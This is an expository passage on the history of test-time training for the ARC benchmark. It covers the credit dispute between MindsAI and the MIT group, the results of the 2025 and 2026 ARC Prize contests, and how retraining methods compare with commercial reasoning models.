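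Theorists have since tried to explain why such brief training works. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, analysed simplified models that train on the examples in their own prompts. Hübotter et al. (2026), in *Specialization After Generalization*, argue that specialising can reduce errors even on data that resembles the training set. MindsAI and the MIT group both attribute the gains on ARC to adapting to unfamiliar rules, but if Hübotter et al. are right, that may not be the only cause.

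### Test-time training before MindsAI

Researchers were training models for individual test cases long before anyone tried it on ARC. In 1992, Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik proposed local learning, which fits a small model to only the training examples most similar to a new case, then uses that model for the case. In 2018, Ben Krause and colleagues used a related technique called dynamic evaluation, in which a language model updates its weights on the text it has just read to adapt to the rest of the document.

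Yu Sun and colleagues used the name "test-time training" in 2020 for their work on image recognition. A test photograph comes without a label, so their program rotated it and trained the model to recognise the angle. This adjusted the model to photographs that differed from its training data, such as blurrier ones. In 2024, Moritz Hardt and Sun applied local learning to large language models by retrieving passages similar to the test text and fine-tuning the models on them.

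None of these methods suits ARC without changes. Retrieval is of limited use when every puzzle has its own rule, and learning to recognise a grid's orientation teaches a model little about how to turn an input into an output. But an ARC puzzle, unlike a test photograph, comes with a few solved examples, and the new step was to train on those. Cole and Osman describe their method as a form of the test-time training that Sun and colleagues introduced, and do not claim to have invented the general idea.

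### Who deserves credit for what

In the first version of their paper, Akyürek and colleagues cited MindsAI's June 2024 interview on Machine Learning Street Talk for "promising results using TTT". They also called their own data generation and voting novel. The revised manuscript doesn't mention Cole, Osman or the interview in its text, references or appendices. It still cites Hodel for RE-ARC, and also cites the contest organisers' technical report, which credits MindsAI. The MIT group gives no reason for the change, which may have happened simply because they rewrote the section on related work.

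Cole and Osman call the MIT paper "an interesting replication" of their approach and write that it builds on their 2023 post and the 2024 interview.

MindsAI has a good case for priority. The team had discussed test-time fine-tuning in public for over a year, and the organisers recommended the interview to contestants in *Community Newsletter 3*. The MIT group knew of the interview and cited it. The two systems also share the same main steps, from training on synthetic puzzles to voting over transformed copies. MindsAI had already named the voting procedure AIRV, so at most the second stage of the MIT group's vote was new. The revised manuscript makes the omission look worse, because it describes building practice tasks from the demonstration pairs as "our key insight", while Cole and Osman describe the same step as theirs.

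The MIT group can reply that nobody could have copied the recipe from the interviews. Barbadillo had to guess how MindsAI made its practice puzzles, and the MIT group could have reached the same fairly natural answer on its own. The general idea came from older work, which the MIT paper cites. Akyürek and colleagues also released their code and data, tested the method's parts separately, and showed that it works on language tasks. Other researchers could check and reuse all of this while MindsAI's system was still private.

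The MIT group used a different model, a different way of updating it and different test puzzles from MindsAI, and had no access to the original system, so "replication" is too strong a word for their work. But their practice puzzles and voting method largely match MindsAI's, so "novel" is too strong a word for those parts. The citation in the first version, which the revised manuscript should have kept, shows that the group knew MindsAI had made test-time training work on ARC, and this probably encouraged them to study it. There is no comparable evidence that they took the details from MindsAI, apart from Hodel's generator, which they openly used.

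## What became of the method in 2025 and 2026?

By the end of 2024, anyone could download the ARChitects' or the MIT group's version of test-time training, but MindsAI's version was still private. In a job advertisement that December, Tufa Labs (2024), a small independent research group, wrote that it "has acquired the MindsAI team recently" and was hiring people to work on the team's main system. Tufa planned to solve ARC first, use that success to raise money, and then move on to harder benchmarks.

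In June 2025, Cole and Osman published the first full account of a method they had used since 2023. Their paper describes MindsAI as Tufa's core research team. ARC Prize (2025) gave the paper one of that year's eight honourable mentions. Another went to the ARChitects' paper on scoring answers by multiplying probabilities.

### The 2025 contest

ARC Prize 2025 used ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as the first benchmark but harder puzzles. Entrants had 12 hours on four L4 graphics cards to answer 240 puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*. That allows three minutes per puzzle, or twelve minutes of a single card's time. The top three teams all built on work from 2024, and their scores on the private set were much lower than the scores on ARC-AGI-1 had been:

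| Team | Score | Kept from 2024 | New in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24.03% | The ARChitects' style of test-time training | Small recursive networks, a new supply of synthetic puzzles |
| The ARChitects | 16.53% | Scoring answers on transformed copies of the puzzle | A diffusion model that revises its own output |
| MindsAI | 12.64% | TTFT and combining answers from transformed copies | Tokenizer dropout, changes to pretraining |

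NVARC was a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA. One member, Jean-François Puget, had been a runner-up for the 2024 paper awards with a different kind of model. The organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), traces NVARC's entry to the 2024 system built by the ARChitects, another winning team.

NVIDIA explains that long written reasoning and tool use would have exceeded the contest's time limit. The team therefore did the slow reasoning beforehand, while generating synthetic puzzles, and entered a model with four billion parameters, half as many as the ARChitects had used in 2024. NVARC's success fits Cole and Osman's view that brief training at test time works because of heavy preparation, but doesn't prove it. The entry also included recursive networks, and the final score doesn't show how much each part contributed.

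The ARChitects began the year with their old approach and briefly reached the top of the leaderboard on 21 July. They started with a better model, trained for longer and on more data, which had produced their late 56.5% run in 2024. They also switched from pooled training to separate training for each puzzle, as in MindsAI's method. The MIT group's tests had also favoured separate training, but the ARChitects had already experimented with it in 2024, so their own experience may have mattered more than anyone else's example.

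The ARChitects then switched to masked diffusion for their final entry. In this method, a model starts with a blank grid, predicts all the cells, and then revises its predictions. Unlike a left-to-right model, it doesn't have to finalize the top rows first. Cole and Osman had chosen an encoder for a related reason. The ARChitects still scored each candidate on several transformed copies of the puzzle. ARC Prize reports that the new system did substantially better than the old one.

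MindsAI changed its method least. ARC Prize describes the entry as a heavily engineered pipeline that combined TTFT with answers from many augmented copies. One addition was tokenizer dropout, which usually means randomly varying how text is split into tokens so that the model doesn't depend on a single way of writing the puzzle.

The same description gives the team's score as 15.42%, which matches ARC Prize's leaderboard during the contest. Its final private score was 12.64%. Barbadillo, who had extended MindsAI's method the year before, dropped from 11.94% to 6.53% and came fifth, so the two rankings were probably based on different puzzles. Giotto.ai, which had led with 27.08%, is missing from the final list of winners, and ARC Prize didn't explain why in its results announcement.

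In 2025, MindsAI won $5,000 and released the code for that year's system. It had not released its code for the 2024 contest, when people most wanted to see it. By the time of the 2025 release, a team using another group's version of test-time training had scored almost twice as high as MindsAI.

### Training without a large language model

Some of the 2025 paper awards went to researchers who kept training on test puzzles but dropped the language model. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the $50,000 first prize with the seven-million-parameter Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM starts with a rough answer and a set of working values. It updates the working values several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC used components based on TRM in its winning entry.

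McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, which also got an honourable mention, dealt with the contest's time limit by training a recursive network in advance and then adapting it to the hidden puzzles, as MindsAI had done with a language model. The network scored 6.67% on ARC-AGI-2, close to TRM's 8%, though the two scores may not be from the same puzzles.

Isaac Liao and A. Gu took third place in the paper awards with CompressARC, which uses no pretraining. For each puzzle, it creates a new network of only 76,000 parameters, sets the weights at random, and trains the network on that puzzle alone. The program searches for the shortest description from which the network can reproduce the puzzle's known grids. A description that captures the rule is shorter than one that lists every cell, so compressing the puzzle pushes the network towards the rule. CompressARC solved 20%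 of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking roughly 20 minutes per puzzle on an RTX 4070, a gaming graphics card.

That result qualifies what Cole and Osman say about preparation, because a suitable network can solve about a fifth of those puzzles without earlier examples. But the network scored only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, and every system that scored higher trained on more than one puzzle.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* also starts with random weights, but trains a single small transformer on all the public puzzles together, including the known parts of the evaluation puzzles. The model solved 44% of the public evaluation set after an hour and a half on one RTX 5090. If the 67 cents covers all 400 puzzles, each puzzle cost about a sixth of a cent. The model scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

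Vakde's network processes one pair of grids at a time, so it can't compare several demonstrations of a rule the way MindsAI's model does. Instead, the program learns an embedding, a separate set of numbers for each puzzle, and adds it to the input. The embedding identifies the puzzle, and training can store in it what is particular to that puzzle's rule. This may be why single pairs are enough for Vakde even though they worked badly in the MIT group's tests. The MIT model had no such embedding and had to infer the rule from the demonstrations in its prompt.

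Other prize-winning papers combined training with different approaches. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer applied it to program synthesis in SOAR, a system in which a language model searches for programs and then trains on the record of its own searches. This raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-1 to as much as 52%. *ARC-AGI is a Vision Problem!*, by Hu and colleagues, treats the puzzles as images instead of text.

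All this work resembles MindsAI's in some way, but that is only weak evidence that MindsAI influenced it. ARC Prize traces TRM to an earlier system called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, Vakde presents his network as an upgrade of his own previous one, and CompressARC starts from a theory of data compression. These stated origins don't document any influence from MindsAI, though they don't rule it out.

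*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) combines NVARC's open code with AlexNot, a program-search system that uses no neural network. AlexNot takes 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set on its own. It could get through the contest's 240 puzzles in under five minutes, which left plenty of time to run NVARC's system as well. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The exact gain over NVARC alone is uncertain, because NVARC's 24.03% was its final private score and the leaderboard may use other puzzles. The BARC group had found a similar advantage in 2024 from combining programs with direct prediction.

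### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize tightened its rules on secrecy for 2026. In 2024, MindsAI could keep its code secret and still top the leaderboard, though it gave up the prize. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the organisers remove any prize-eligible entrant who doesn't release the code. The target was 85% on the private set within the contest's computing limits.

Four teams passed it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, placed first in the 4 December results with 91.25%, up from a best score of 24.03% a year earlier. Tufa Labs came second. Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

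Neither account says whether Chen's system changed its weights during the test. Faisal attributes the year's progress in general to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", but a system can also adapt by keeping notes or running code, without changing its weights. He mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. So small networks had improved a good deal since TRM but were still far behind the winners.

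Tufa Labs also won a separate contest on ARC-AGI-3, with 72.56%. This benchmark replaces the grid puzzles with small video games that have no instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games have no demonstration pairs, so a program can't make leave-one-out tasks as MindsAI did. To train at test time, it would have to use data from its own play.

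Tufa's best-documented entry, The Duck, used a different method and led the contest at the end of June. ARC Prize (2026) describes it as a language model that writes and runs Python code to examine the game and choose its moves, and mentions no retraining during play. The model is Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The program keeps the instructions and recent history in the prompt and deletes the oldest messages to make room. Tufa credited its gains to better base models and the use of images, and found that hand-built tools made the results worse. The contest had months left to run, so the final entry may have differed.

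It isn't clear how much of this was MindsAI's work, so Tufa's 2026 results can't simply be credited to MindsAI. Dries Smit led development of the Tufa entry that won a preview of the ARC-AGI-3 contest in August 2025, and Jack Cole was its "Adviser/Reviewer", according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. In 2026, the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*, which Tufa sponsors, introduced the company's ARC-AGI-3 team as Benjamin Crouzier, Jeroen Cottaar, Smit, Stefano Viel and Michal Tesnar. Cole and Osman are not on that list. They may have worked on the ARC-AGI-2 entry, but Faisal names only the company.

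### Models that reason at length

Meanwhile, commercial reasoning models were getting higher scores by another method. They write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, which lets them test ideas, correct mistakes and try other approaches without any change to their weights. The chains vary widely in length. On one ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and its Deep Think version used 138,000.

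When the 2025 contest closed, retraining a small model was still a cheap way to get a moderate score on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. NVARC's system, which retrained a small model, got about two-thirds of that score at $0.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq got 54% at about $30 per puzzle by having Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its work.

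A year later, ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Chen's offline system is within five points of the best of them, although the contest and the commercial tests probably use different hidden puzzles. Smaller models had improved too. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same series as the model in The Duck, scored 42.4% without special training on each puzzle, well above NVARC's result. Some of the contest's rise from 24% to 91% could therefore have come from better starting models rather than from what the winners did at test time.

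The commercial scores may also partly reflect familiarity with ARC. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to the benchmark's colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The organisers concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, and that models were probably overfitting to both versions of the benchmark, intentionally or not. They could not tell how much this helped. MindsAI and NVARC also prepared with huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles, so neither kind of system shows how well a model handles a type of problem it has never seen.

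ARC-AGI-3 shows adaptation without retraining more clearly, because the setup around a model can vary while the model stays the same. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes a standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, from one that also preserves its earlier reasoning. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the first and 100% with the second, so better memory alone added about 30 points.

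### The forecast for 2026

In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues predicted that test-time training would become the main way for language-model systems to improve on tasks outside their original training. They thought it would take a couple of years to reach commercial products, because it is harder to build into them than program synthesis is. A company that serves many customers from one set of weights would have to train and manage a variant for each task. They expected that "it, or a derivative, should become popular from 2026 onwards".

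Test-time training was already popular in the ARC contests in 2025. Both NVARC and MindsAI used it that year, and researchers were applying it to networks a tiny fraction of the size of a language model. Outside the contests, Akyürek and colleagues had shown that it could help with language tasks, and theorists were still studying it in 2026.

The larger prediction has held up poorly so far. The commercial models that now lead on ARC-AGI-2 achieved their scores with long reasoning, and ARC Prize does not describe them as training on each puzzle. OpenAI's o3 was an early sign of this in December 2024, the month the report first came out.

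It stretches the word too far to call a chain of thought "a derivative" of test-time training, which would make the forecast true. The 2024 report defined test-time training as fine-tuning a model on the puzzle's demonstration pairs, and a chain of thought doesn't change the model's weights. In its analysis of 2025, ARC Prize did put test-time training of small networks, repeated revision of programs and long chains of thought into one category, "refinement loops", because each improves an answer step by step using some kind of feedback.
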